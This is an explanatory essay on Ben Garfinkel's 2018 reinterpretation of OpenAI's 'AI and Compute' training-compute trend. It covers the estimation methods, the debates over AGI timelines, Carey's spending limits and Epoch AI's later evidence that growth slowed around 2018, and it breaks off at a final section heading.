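# Ben Garfinkel's 2018 reappraisal of OpenAI's "AI and Compute" trend

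## What did OpenAI's "AI and Compute" measure, and what was it taken to show?

"AI and Compute" is an analysis of how much computation is used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published it on the laboratory's blog on 16 May 2018. They estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, whereas computer chips had historically taken around two years to double in power. Many readers took this as a sign that very capable AI was near. In December 2018 Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that the same data could equally be a reason to expect a slowdown.

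### Training compute

The AI systems in question are artificial neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs an example through the network (the forward pass), compares the output with the right answer, works backwards to find how much each number contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the numbers slightly. It repeats this many millions of times. Almost all of the work is addition and multiplication, and training compute is the number of these operations, called FLOPs, in the run that produces a finished model.

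In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, more data and more compute. They chose to measure compute because it is the one that outsiders can readily quantify. They counted compute per model, which they argued was the quantity most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The speed of a single chip leaves out how many chips a laboratory uses. The capacity of a data centre overstates the compute used for any one model, because in practice researchers could spread the training of one network over only so many chips before extra ones stopped helping.

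OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. Like a kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time. OpenAI's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, plotted the compute used for results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were published with enough detail to calculate it. The chart therefore records the projects that used the most compute, and shows little about what a typical researcher was using.

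### The two ways of estimating it

Where a paper described its network fully, OpenAI counted the operations. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks, is the simplest case. It trained on 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times. One forward pass took about 0.75 billion "multiply-adds", each of which is two operations, and a forward and a backward pass together cost about three times as much as a forward pass alone:

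1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 operations ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

(The rounded inputs printed here multiply to slightly more, about 4.9 × 10^17; the total is OpenAI's.)

Where a paper gave too little detail, OpenAI worked from the hardware: the number of chips, times the rated speed of each, times the days of training, times an assumed utilisation, meaning the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. For graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most of these networks trained, the usual assumption was 33 per cent. AlexNet's creators reported that training took five to six days on two GPUs, each capable of 0.00158 petaflop/s:

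2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two answers differ by about 7 per cent. The gap is wider elsewhere. For Neural Architecture Search, a Google method in which a program tries out thousands of network designs, the operation count gives 22 petaflop/s-days and the hardware estimate gives 31. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend this steep. A threefold error at one end of the series adds or removes about 1.6 doublings out of 18, which changes the doubling time by less than a tenth.

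Some points are less reliable than that. The figure for Google's neural translation system, 79 petaflop/s-days, includes a multiplier of about 32, which OpenAI added because the production version had used far more data than the published one, though exactly how much more was uncertain. The figure for Neural Architecture Search covers the training of 12,800 separate networks, so it is compute "per model" only in a loose sense. The appendix of worked examples contains no calculation for AlphaGo Zero, the system at the top of the chart.

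### The result

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, puts its training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. That is about 320,000 times AlexNet's 0.0058, in line with OpenAI's headline figure of a more than 300,000-fold increase. An increase of this size is a little over 18 doublings, which take about five years at 3.4 months each, roughly the time between the two systems.

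OpenAI compared this growth with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip, and with it the chip's computing power, doubles about every two years. It noted that training compute would have increased only about sevenfold over the same period if it had kept pace with Moore's law.

Doubling times are hard to compare by eye. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so a doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of 2^3.53, or about 11.5 times a year. Small differences in *d* compound quickly:

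| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | about 205,000 times |
| 3.5 months | 10.8 times | about 145,000 times |
| 5.2 months | 5 times | about 3,000 times |
| 18 months | 1.6 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |

The 5.2-month row matches the fivefold yearly growth that the research group Epoch AI reports for leading language models since 2020.

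Quotations from 2018 often have slightly different numbers because OpenAI later corrected its post. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the first version, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, compared with 18 months for Moore's law, which would have produced a 12-fold rise. The change from 3.5 to 3.4 months looks like rounding, since the line fitted to the data in the first version already had a doubling time of 3.43 months. The correction also changed the doubling time for Moore's law to two years, which affects the impression the post makes more because it lowers the comparison figure from 12-fold to 7-fold.

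OpenAI also added older systems to the chart, starting with the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. From then until 2012, compute doubled about every two years, matching Moore's law, and the steep climb began only after that. OpenAI remarked that the "AI winters", periods when funding and enthusiasm for the field collapsed, had little visible effect on the series. However, the older estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, and the series leaves out expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which attracted much of the investment in those decades.

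### What drove the growth, and what could end it

Better chips explain only a small part of the rise. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Its own figures for two projects provide a rough check. AlexNet ran on 2 chips for five and a half days, and Neural Architecture Search ran on 800 chips for 28 days. The hardware-based estimate of compute for the later project is more than 5,000 times as large, the product of 400 times as many chips, a run five times as long, and chips about 2.7 times as fast.

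The growth also came in steps. Until 2014 few groups had the infrastructure to train on many GPUs, and most results used between one and eight. From 2014 to 2016 the large projects used 10 to 100, but the usual method, giving each chip a different batch of examples, brought diminishing returns. After 2016 new techniques, such as very large batches and the self-play used by AlphaGo Zero, in which thousands of games can run in parallel, made it possible to use more chips effectively, at least for some applications.

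OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency, but it thought both limits were some way off. The hardware used for the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Companies also owned far more chips for running finished models, and could switch these to training. OpenAI thought that, with enough economic incentive, the growth could continue for "several more years".

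OpenAI made a cautious forecast, calling it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term" and adding that past trends could not settle how long it would last or what would happen meanwhile. OpenAI also wrote that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably "at least within many current domains", though sometimes it only exposed the weaknesses of the algorithms. An appendix listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models. That work used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's total. OpenAI advised preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities" for as long as the trend held.

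### The stronger readings

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, presented the figures to Congress within six weeks, at a hearing of two House subcommittees on 26 June 2018. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, might be in reach sooner than people commonly expected. Others at the hearing were more sceptical. According to the transcript, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the chairwoman, Barbara Comstock, said AGI was decades away. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, thought it unlikely to arrive in full for decades, "if at all".

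His argument covered the same three inputs. He said data was becoming less of a constraint because new systems could learn from ordinary unlabelled text or use compute to generate their own data. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, played 180 years of games against itself every day. Compute had grown 300,000-fold. On algorithms, he said nobody knew whether the coming compute, with modest improvements in method, would be enough. His conclusion on AGI was that "we can't confidently rule it out". In an interview with VentureBeat the day before, *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), he described the field as "in a bit of a fog" about how far its simple ideas would go.

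He was much bolder about compute. He told the subcommittees that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. He compared this to a phone battery that lasts a day today coming to last 800 years and, five years later, 100 million years. The arithmetic shows that he meant this literally. A 300,000-fold increase turns one day into about 820 years, and reaching 100 million years in five more years requires compute to keep doubling every 3.5 months, a further 145,000-fold increase. Brockman's written version, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, is looser. In it, he expects the trend to continue but gives no date, and he promises only "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years, which much slower growth would also satisfy.

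OpenAI's post in May had warned against being confident that the trend would stop, but at the hearing Brockman predicted that it would continue. He attributed the growth partly to faster computers and partly to learning how to train on many of them at once, and didn't mention the willingness to pay that the post had emphasized. The omission matters because cost was the most likely thing to stop the trend. Carey, writing two weeks after the hearing, called the five-year forecast "bold". He estimated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, and that private companies would be unable to afford them before the five years ended.

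OpenAI's leaders kept using the trend this way through the autumn. The abstract for Brockman's September keynote, *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI* (2018), cites the 3.5-month doubling alongside the laboratory's recent results in robotics, games and language, which it attributes to simple ideas and large amounts of computation. In November Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and the research director, told a conference that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018), his evidence included the 300,000-fold rise in compute and measured gains in performance, such as a fall in the error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.1 per cent in 2016. The performance gains make his argument stronger than one based on compute alone, because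 compute figures don't measure what AI systems can do.

Readers outside OpenAI also inferred that AI would advance rapidly. In *On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, one of them recalled reasoning that Moore's law had produced the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet, so a doubling more than five times as fast ought to bring huge advances in AI almost at once. The same post acknowledges that the analogy is weaker than it looks. Moore's law made computation cheaper for everybody, whereas most of the growth in OpenAI's chart came from a few organisations buying more of it. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel thought the optimistic reading was "pretty common" and cited Brockman, who had used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible.

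## What did Garfinkel argue, and does the argument follow?

Garfinkel published his reply as a guest post on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence about the future of AI. The post is a few paragraphs long, with most of the qualifications in footnotes. Danny Hernandez, who co-wrote OpenAI's analysis, commented on a draft. AI Impacts revised the post slightly at Garfinkel's request in February 2019. This seems to have softened the wording, since a copy on LessWrong has "the opposite interpretation" where the post now has "a more pessimistic interpretation".

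### The steps of the argument

Garfinkel argued that if people before May 2018 had underestimated how fast training compute was growing, they had overestimated the returns on compute, meaning how much more capable a system becomes with each doubling. They had already seen what AI systems could do, and OpenAI's figures implied that this progress had taken far more compute than they thought. Garfinkel added that they had also overestimated how long the growth could last. For this he relied on Carey, who expected the trend to run into physical and financial limits within the decade.

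He then borrowed OpenAI's assumption that growing compute is one of the main drivers of AI progress. If so, and barring major changes to the status quo, progress should slow down "pretty soon" because of the limits on compute growth. Because of the low returns, people should also expect to be "underwhelmed by how far along we are when the slowdown hits".

Garfinkel concluded only that people should not be too quick to treat the OpenAI data as evidence that dramatically more capable systems were coming soon. He did not say when the slowdown would happen or estimate how large it would be.

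### A worked example

Suppose the best AI systems gained 10 units on a scale of capability in five years, and each doubling of compute adds the same number of units. Assume for now that compute produced the whole gain. Someone who believed that compute doubled every two years would count 2.5 doublings, worth 4 units each. At a doubling time of 3.4 months, there were about 17.6 doublings, worth about 0.57 units each.

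This person's forecast should now depend on how fast compute keeps growing. If it continues to double every 3.4 months, there are 3.53 doublings a year, which at 0.57 units each add 2 units. This is the highest of the three forecasts considered here, and it matches the earlier forecast of 10 units in five years. If compute grows only fivefold a year, the annual gain falls to 1.3 units. If it returns to doubling every two years, the annual gain is 0.28 units, a seventh of the old pace.

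Combining the new growth rate with the old estimate of returns gives a higher forecast. At 4 units of progress per doubling, 3.53 doublings a year would produce 14 units a year, seven times the progress anyone had seen. Readers who reasoned from Moore's law that much faster doubling must bring much faster advances were making roughly this mistake.

The example also shows why the final level would be lower than expected. Suppose that cost and physics leave room for 20 more doublings, about a millionfold increase. These would add 80 units over 40 years under the old beliefs, but under the new ones they would add about 11 units and run out in less than six years.

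It is extreme to credit compute with all the progress. If better algorithms and data supplied half of the 10 units and keep supplying 1 unit a year, the slowdown is much gentler:

| Growth of compute after 2018 | Doublings a year | Yearly gain if compute drove all progress | Yearly gain if compute drove half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 3.53 | 2.0 units | 2.0 units |
| 5 times a year | 2.32 | 1.3 units | 1.7 units |
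| Doubling every 24 months | 0.5 | 0.28 units | 1.1 units |

The figures in the last column are too optimistic if researchers need growing amounts of compute to find better algorithms, because a slowdown in compute growth would then slow algorithmic progress too.

### Who had underestimated compute?

Both of Garfinkel's premises begin with "if we were previously underestimating", but not everyone was. The laboratories that ran the largest projects had bought the chips and presumably knew roughly how fast their own use was growing. Outsiders were more likely to be surprised. In *On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 reply to Garfinkel, the blogger johncrox wrote that OpenAI's analysis "blew me away".

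Many other readers probably had no estimate of the returns on compute for the new data to correct. The point about sustainability still applies to them, because they had been extrapolating AI progress without knowing that it depended on compute growing more than tenfold a year.

Garfinkel's premise that the growth was unsustainable holds because most of it came from using more chips and spending more money, which can't continue at that pace for long. If chips themselves had been improving at this rate, discovering the trend would have given little reason to expect it to end early.

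### How well could people observe capability?

The argument keeps capability fixed and lets the estimate of returns fall. In *On AI and Compute*, johncrox questioned this with a simple formula:

Capability = Compute × Algorithms

"Algorithms" here means how effectively a system turns compute into capability. OpenAI had found that compute was greater than people thought, so either capability was also greater or the algorithms were worse. His first reaction was to raise his estimate of capability, whereas Garfinkel lowered the estimate of algorithms. Which response is right depends on how precisely people could observe capability. He conceded that Garfinkel's was probably the right default, with "some leeway" to revise capability upward.

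Garfinkel's premise about returns holds even if observers made quite large errors in judging capability. In the worked example, returns would have stayed at 4 units per doubling only if the true gain over the five years was about 70 units, which would mean observers missed six-sevenths of the progress. If they had missed half of it, the true gain would be 20 units and each doubling would be worth 1.1, still far below 4.

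A commenter on the post found a different weakness. The formula describes levels at one moment, but people had observed how capability changed as compute grew, which is little evidence of how good algorithms currently are. The formula works better in terms of change, with the gain in capability equal to the number of compute doublings times the returns per doubling, plus whatever better algorithms contributed. If capability rose by 10 units over 17.6 doublings, then however much of the gain came from algorithms, the returns can't exceed 0.57 units per doubling unless algorithms were getting worse.

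Another commenter asked johncrox whether he would accept Garfinkel's point if he knew what level of capability amounted to human-level AI, such as learning to play Atari video games from only 10,000 samples of play. He said he would, as long as people in the field had known roughly where AI stood on that measure, and how fast it was advancing, before OpenAI published. But he doubted that anyone could find such a measure, since a system might pass the Atari test without being at all general.

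The commenter replied that researchers' judgement already serves as a weak measure of this kind, because they consider how a system gets its results as well as the results themselves. For example, Uber's Go-Explore program got a very high score on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, but many researchers were unimpressed because of the assumptions built into its method. The commenter trusted forecasts based on such judgements more than forecasts based on compute alone, and thought that people who made them without knowing how fast compute was growing should now expect AGI later. johncrox trusted his own judgement less. He wrote that the best he could do was "GPT-2 impressed me a lot more than AlphaStar", comparing OpenAI's 2019 language model with DeepMind's StarCraft II program.

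Garfinkel and johncrox ended up disagreeing mainly about whether anyone could tell how fast AI had been progressing. Johncrox's doubt was reasonable, because in 2018 there was no agreed measure of progress across tasks. But the optimistic reading would hold only if people had badly misjudged how fast AI was progressing.

### Did low spending leave ample room to grow?

The largest training runs of 2018 used hardware that had cost only millions of dollars, so companies could afford much larger ones. But at the pace OpenAI had measured, the cost would rise from $5 million to $5 billion in less than three years. That thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, at 3.4 months each. Falling chip prices would extend this period somewhat, and slower growth would extend it much more.

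The low starting point also helps explain why growth had been so fast. In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Hernandez said AlexNet had run on "approximately somebody's souped-up gaming rig". A large company can move from one researcher's desktop to hundreds of chips in a data centre relatively easily, but only once.

Hernandez said companies had spent more because scaling up systems made them better, and would continue as long as the returns exceeded the costs. Running a popular model can cost far more than training it. He recalled that Google had once calculated it would need to double its data centres if about a fifth of searches came by voice. A company facing bills that large has good reason to spend heavily on training a model that is better or cheaper to run.

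Low returns per doubling need not mean low returns per dollar, which complicates Garfinkel's argument. In the worked example, a doubling is worth 0.57 units whether it costs $1 million or $1 billion, and a company may still find the more expensive one profitable if the resulting product has enough customers. Garfinkel's reasoning supports the view that the growth rate of 2012 to 2017 would end fairly soon, but it doesn't show how much compute the largest runs would be using by then.

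### The comparison with other sciences

Garfinkel regarded the pessimistic reading as "something like the default one". He observed that people in other fields nearly always treat rapidly rising research inputs as a cause for concern, and argued that anyone who treats AI differently should have clear and compelling reasons.

One was Eroom's law in drug discovery ("Moore" spelled backwards). Jack Scannell and colleagues, who coined the name in 2012, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of around 80-fold after inflation. The technology for finding drugs improved greatly over the same period.

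The other was *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2018 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists. They compared the growth of output in several fields with the number of researchers producing it. They found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated that research effort across the American economy had to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

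The chip example can also be used against Garfinkel. The productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, yet Moore's law held for decades because the industry kept hiring researchers. So falling returns don't cause a slowdown if inputs grow fast enough to make up for them. But AI looked less able than the chip industry to sustain such growth. The chip industry took about four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold, while training compute grew by that much every 14 months. Even the dollar cost of that compute, at the rate Carey estimated, rose 18-fold in less than two years.

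The comparison is also looser because nobody in 2018 could count advances in AI the way regulators count new drugs or engineers count the components on a chip. It was therefore unclear whether rising inputs were producing steady progress in AI, as they had in the other two fields, or accelerating progress. Garfinkel's examples are a good reason to ask the optimists for an argument, but they can't show that the optimists were wrong.

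### A threshold set by the human brain

In a footnote, Garfinkel described one way of arguing for the optimistic reading. Instead of extrapolating from past progress, it sets a target, the smallest amount of compute that could produce a system with the same functionality as the human brain. The argument then needs three parts:

(a) an estimate of this amount, from evidence unrelated to the current returns on compute;

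(b) a prediction that this much compute will be available before growth reaches its limits;

(c) a case that having it would be nearly enough to train, quickly, systems that can do a large portion of what people do.

The argument depends on the independence required in (a). If someone set the target by extrapolating from current returns, learning that each doubling yields less would move the target further away, and the faster growth of compute would bring it no nearer. If the target is independent, faster growth means reaching it earlier, perhaps in five years instead of ten. Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make all three parts convincing at once. He added that even if someone managed it, the OpenAI data would mostly change how soon "near-term AGI" might come and would do little to make it more probable.

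*On AI and Compute* attempts such an argument. For (a), johncrox favoured estimates that compare parts of the brain with software doing a similar job. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared the retina with machine-vision programs and estimated 10^13 operations a second for the whole brain, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil had estimated 10^16. At Kurzweil's figure, the 18 years of brain activity that johncrox took from Carey as a yardstick come to roughly 10^25 operations. AlphaGo Zero had used about 10^23, so growth of tenfold a year would close the gap in two years.

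This only narrowly satisfies (b). johncrox expected the trend to last about another two and a half years, and admitted that if the true figure were more than a couple of orders of magnitude higher, the necessary hardware could be many decades away. He largely gave up (c), writing that once the hardware existed the field would be "left waiting on algorithmic advances". One commenter also objected that the 18-year yardstick leaves out the evolution that produced the brain, and argued that in machine learning the search for a good design often takes more compute than the final training run.

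Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, later made a much more detailed forecast of this type. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, she gave non-negligible probability to requirements anywhere from 10^24 to 10^50 operations, and separately forecast chip prices, algorithmic efficiency and willingness to spend. That range spans about 86 doublings, which would take 24 years at 3.4 months each and more than 170 years at two years each. Her range supports Garfinkel's doubt about (a), since an estimate this wide is compatible with almost any date.

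A related objection, which does not need a precise threshold, is that capability might jump at some point, whereas the worked example assumes that every doubling is worth the same. Hernandez told 80,000 Hours that human brains look mostly like chimpanzee brains scaled up about fourfold, though he acknowledged that people dispute this. He said a tenfold increase in compute could "easily push you over such an edge". johncrox reasoned similarly from neuron counts, which put AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, at about the level of a blackbird. If capability does jump, low average returns up to 2018 are a poor guide to later returns. But OpenAI's data does not show where a jump might occur, so the case for expecting one has to rest on other evidence.

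### Whose compute matters?

Garfinkel pointed out in his last footnote that OpenAI had measured only the best-funded projects. Those are the right projects to measure if AI progress depends on what the team with the most compute can do. If progress depends more on how much compute a typical talented researcher has, the data implies "relatively little about future progress". This caveat weakens the pessimistic reading as much as the optimistic one, because slower compute growth in the best-funded projects would also matter less.

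Some people doubted that compute was the main constraint. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research by Rohin Shah, then at the University of California, Berkeley, covered a post by Kythe in the same issue as Garfinkel's. Kythe noted that researchers often ignored known techniques for training faster and used wasteful methods to tune their systems, and inferred that they had compute to spare. Shah answered that academics mostly thought they needed new ideas, and that the claim about compute applied to big unsolved problems. ImageNet was by then a small problem, requiring roughly 10,000 times less compute than AlphaGo. If he was right, compute could be plentiful for most researchers and still limit the projects on OpenAI's chart.

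### How other forecasters took it

In the Christmas 2018 Alignment Newsletter, Shah summarised Garfinkel's post as saying that the data was "evidence against near-term AGI". In the revised post, Garfinkel made the weaker claim that the data alone should not substantially raise anyone's probability of near-term AGI.

Shah thought the effect depends on how a person forecasts. Someone who thinks AGI requires a fixed amount of compute, estimated independently of current AI, should expect it sooner. Someone who extrapolates from the rate of AI progress should hardly change their forecast at first, since it doesn't use compute, and should then push the date back somewhat for Garfinkel's reasons. Likewise, in the worked example, the forecast stays at 2 units a year while compute keeps growing at the same pace, and drops only when that growth slows. Shah also criticised the post for leaving out algorithms.

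Hernandez drew a weaker conclusion than OpenAI's leaders had. He told 80,000 Hours that his findings had been "a modest update towards more progress" but that this was "not obvious". He agreed with Garfinkel that if the trend had been driving much of the progress, its end would slow progress. He said that how to read the data depended on what a person already believed and how impressive they found current systems.

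Garfinkel touched on the subject again in 2020, when he answered questions online about an interview he had recorded with 80,000 Hours about a year earlier. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he wrote that he didn't think much new evidence for long timelines had emerged over the past few years, "beyond the fact that we still don't have AGI". OpenAI published its data during those years, so he does not seem to have considered the data strong evidence that AGI was far off.

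## Did the growth in training compute slow down?

Garfinkel relied on Carey's July 2018 calculation of the dates by which the largest training runs would cost more than anyone could pay. The growth did slow, but years before those dates, and apparently for a different reason.

### Carey's spending limits

Carey began with two rates. The compute used in the largest runs was growing tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of compute was falling much more slowly, tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend and every 12 years on the recent one. From these he derived his figure of a tenfold rise in cost every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (His arithmetic has a small slip, treating 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. The corrected range is 1.05 to 1.28 years, which brings his dates forward by three to six months.)

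He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. He then set two upper limits on spending. A private company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on all their research and development in a year. The American government might spend $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, the same share it spent at the peak of the Manhattan Project.

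Starting from $10 million, costs would reach the private ceiling in 3.7 to 4.6 years and the government ceiling in 4.9 to 6 years. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper, on top of the usual fall in prices, would add three or four years. Carey therefore expected the trend to end within 3.5 to 10 years, between early 2022 and mid-2028. He called these upper bounds because growth could stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than people hoped. The trend could last much more than a decade only if the whole economy started growing at least tenfold a year.

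### The record since 2018

The largest training runs fell behind OpenAI's trend almost immediately. AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, used about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in May 2020, used about 3 × 10^23, according to Epoch AI. That is less than one doubling in 31 months, whereas the trend would have produced nine. By some higher estimates of AlphaGo Zero's compute, no model passed it until August 2021.

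However, AlphaGo Zero is an awkward starting point. Its predecessor AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used about 22 times as much compute as anything before it, and AlphaGo Zero roughly doubled that. Most of this compute went to simulating games to generate training data, which few other projects did. Because the Go programs were near the end of OpenAI's chart, they made the growth before 2018 look steeper, and they make any trend that starts from them look flatter.

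In a larger set of models, running to February 2022, training compute doubled every 3.7 months over roughly OpenAI's period, close to OpenAI's own figure. Afterwards it doubled every 4.5 months across all the models, but only every 8.7 months among the largest. One explanation is that a single trend slowed at the end of 2017. The other is that a few well-funded laboratories began training far larger models in late 2015, so OpenAI had fitted one trend to two groups. In that case, compute for the ordinary models grew at nearly the same rate throughout, doubling every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months after. The second explanation accounts better for how far the largest models fell below the old trend, though it relies on only seven large models from before 2018.

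By May 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates as in 2022. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest at release, and tested whether a line with a bend fitted their training compute better than a straight line. The bent line fitted better in all of the roughly 1,000 random resamplings of the data. The bend came at about the start of 2018, and afterwards compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

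This fit leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the estimate of later growth to 3.3 times a year. If the fit also allows a jump at the break, the estimate is about 4.4 times a year with the two programs and 4.8 without them. The rate depends on these choices, but every estimate is less than half of OpenAI's 11.5 times a year.

Two other results from the same analysis make the slowdown look smaller. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 6.9 a year from 2010 to June 2020, so part of the apparent fall from 11.5 comes from the few projects that OpenAI chose to plot. Among notable models of all sizes, Epoch AI found no clear break, with compute growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year from 2010 to 2024. The slowdown was confined to the largest models, whose compute stopped growing faster than that of the rest of the field.

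The newer rate has been fairly steady. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4 to 5 times a year, Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, should have taken between 1 and 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The actual figure is estimated at 2 × 10^25. OpenAI's 2018 rate would have given about 3 × 10^26. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still put growth in training compute for leading language models at 5 times a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

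| Models | Period | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chart | 2012 to 2017 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Largest models in the 2022 data | December 2017 to February 2022 | 2.6 times | 8.7 months |
| Ten largest, including the two AlphaGo programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times | 7.0 months |
| Ten largest, excluding them | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
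| Five largest language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

If training compute had grown tenfold a year from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in mid-2025 would have used about 9 × 10^30 operations. The actual largest run at that time, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, or 1/18,000 as much. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips together had the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, each rated at about 10^15 operations a second. At 33 per cent utilisation, OpenAI's usual assumption, they would have needed more than 40 years to perform 9 × 10^30 operations.

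In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Growth of 5 times a year would have produced a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either no company has trained a larger model or one has done so without publishing the figure, and outsiders can't tell which. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) points out that almost none of the leading models of the past year has even a rough public estimate of its training compute. Where estimates exist, they can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more, according to *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026). An error that large matters little to the trend since 2012, but it could hide a change of pace in the past two years.

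### Why the slowdown came so early

Carey's ceiling on private spending was 2,000 times what he thought AlphaGo Zero had cost. Later estimates suggest an even larger gap. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) put the final AlphaGo Zero run at $600,000, counting energy and the share of the chips' value that the run used up, though they consider their estimates for Google's chips accurate only within a factor of five. Carey's figure for the final run alone was about $3 million. On either figure, companies could easily have paid for much larger runs.

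Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation. Until about 2018, researchers were using far less compute than was available to them. Once they found that larger networks worked better, they could quickly increase the compute they used by taking over chips their companies already owned. Training runs beyond about 10^22 operations, a sixteenth of what AlphaGo Zero used, required large purpose-built clusters and better hardware, which took longer to get.

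The number of chips per run fits this account. It more than tripled each year between AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018, the number of chips in the largest runs has grown by a factor of about 1.7 per year, the length of those runs by 1.5, and the speed of the chips by 1.4. Longer runs now contribute almost as much to the growth in compute as additional chips do.

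The best estimate for when growth slowed is January 2018, four months before OpenAI published its analysis and eleven months before Garfinkel replied. The plausible range runs from October 2016 to August 2019, but the slowdown had probably begun before either of them wrote. They could hardly have noticed it, because a few months without a record training run looked no different from an ordinary gap between large projects.

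Garfinkel was therefore right that the growth was unsustainable, although the limits he cited from Carey had little to do with its end. The growth ended because companies had run out of idle chips, not money, so they could still raise their spending at least 2,000-fold before reaching Carey's private ceiling. If they had run out of money, compute could afterwards have grown only as fast as chips became cheaper.

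### How far spending rose

They used much of that room. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4 times a year from 2016. GPT-4 cost about $40 million, calculated on the same basis as AlphaGo Zero's $600,000, and its hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Cottier and colleagues calculated that a single run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That is close to the trend and a fortieth of Carey's private ceiling.

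Total spending has gone well past what Carey thought possible for one project. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by Brockman, now OpenAI's president, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Investment in AI chips and data centres across the industry was approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3 per cent of American GDP. These sums pay for running models for customers as well as for research, so they are not directly comparable to Carey's ceilings, but they show that he underestimated how much private companies would invest in AI.

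Garfinkel had expected a slowdown "barring any major changes to the status quo". The investment boom came too late to affect the slowdown in compute growth, even if it counts as such a change. Epoch AI traces the boom to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, nearly five years after the likely break in the trend.

The boom kept compute growing quickly afterwards. Training costs for leading language models have grown about 3.5-fold a year and compute 5-fold. That is 2.3 doublings of compute a year, about 1.8 from higher spending and only 0.5 from cheaper compute. With flat budgets, compute would have doubled about every two years, as it did before 2012.

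Whether Garfinkel was right depends on what he meant by "unsustainable." If he meant that the pace of 2012 to 2017 would end, he was right even without the exception. If he meant that compute growth would soon return to something like Moore's law, he was wrong unless the exception applies, and it would be generous to apply it. OpenAI had already named willingness to pay as one of the main causes of the original growth, so companies that kept raising their budgets were continuing the status quo, though on a scale that few people in 2018 expected.

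### What a single training run leaves out

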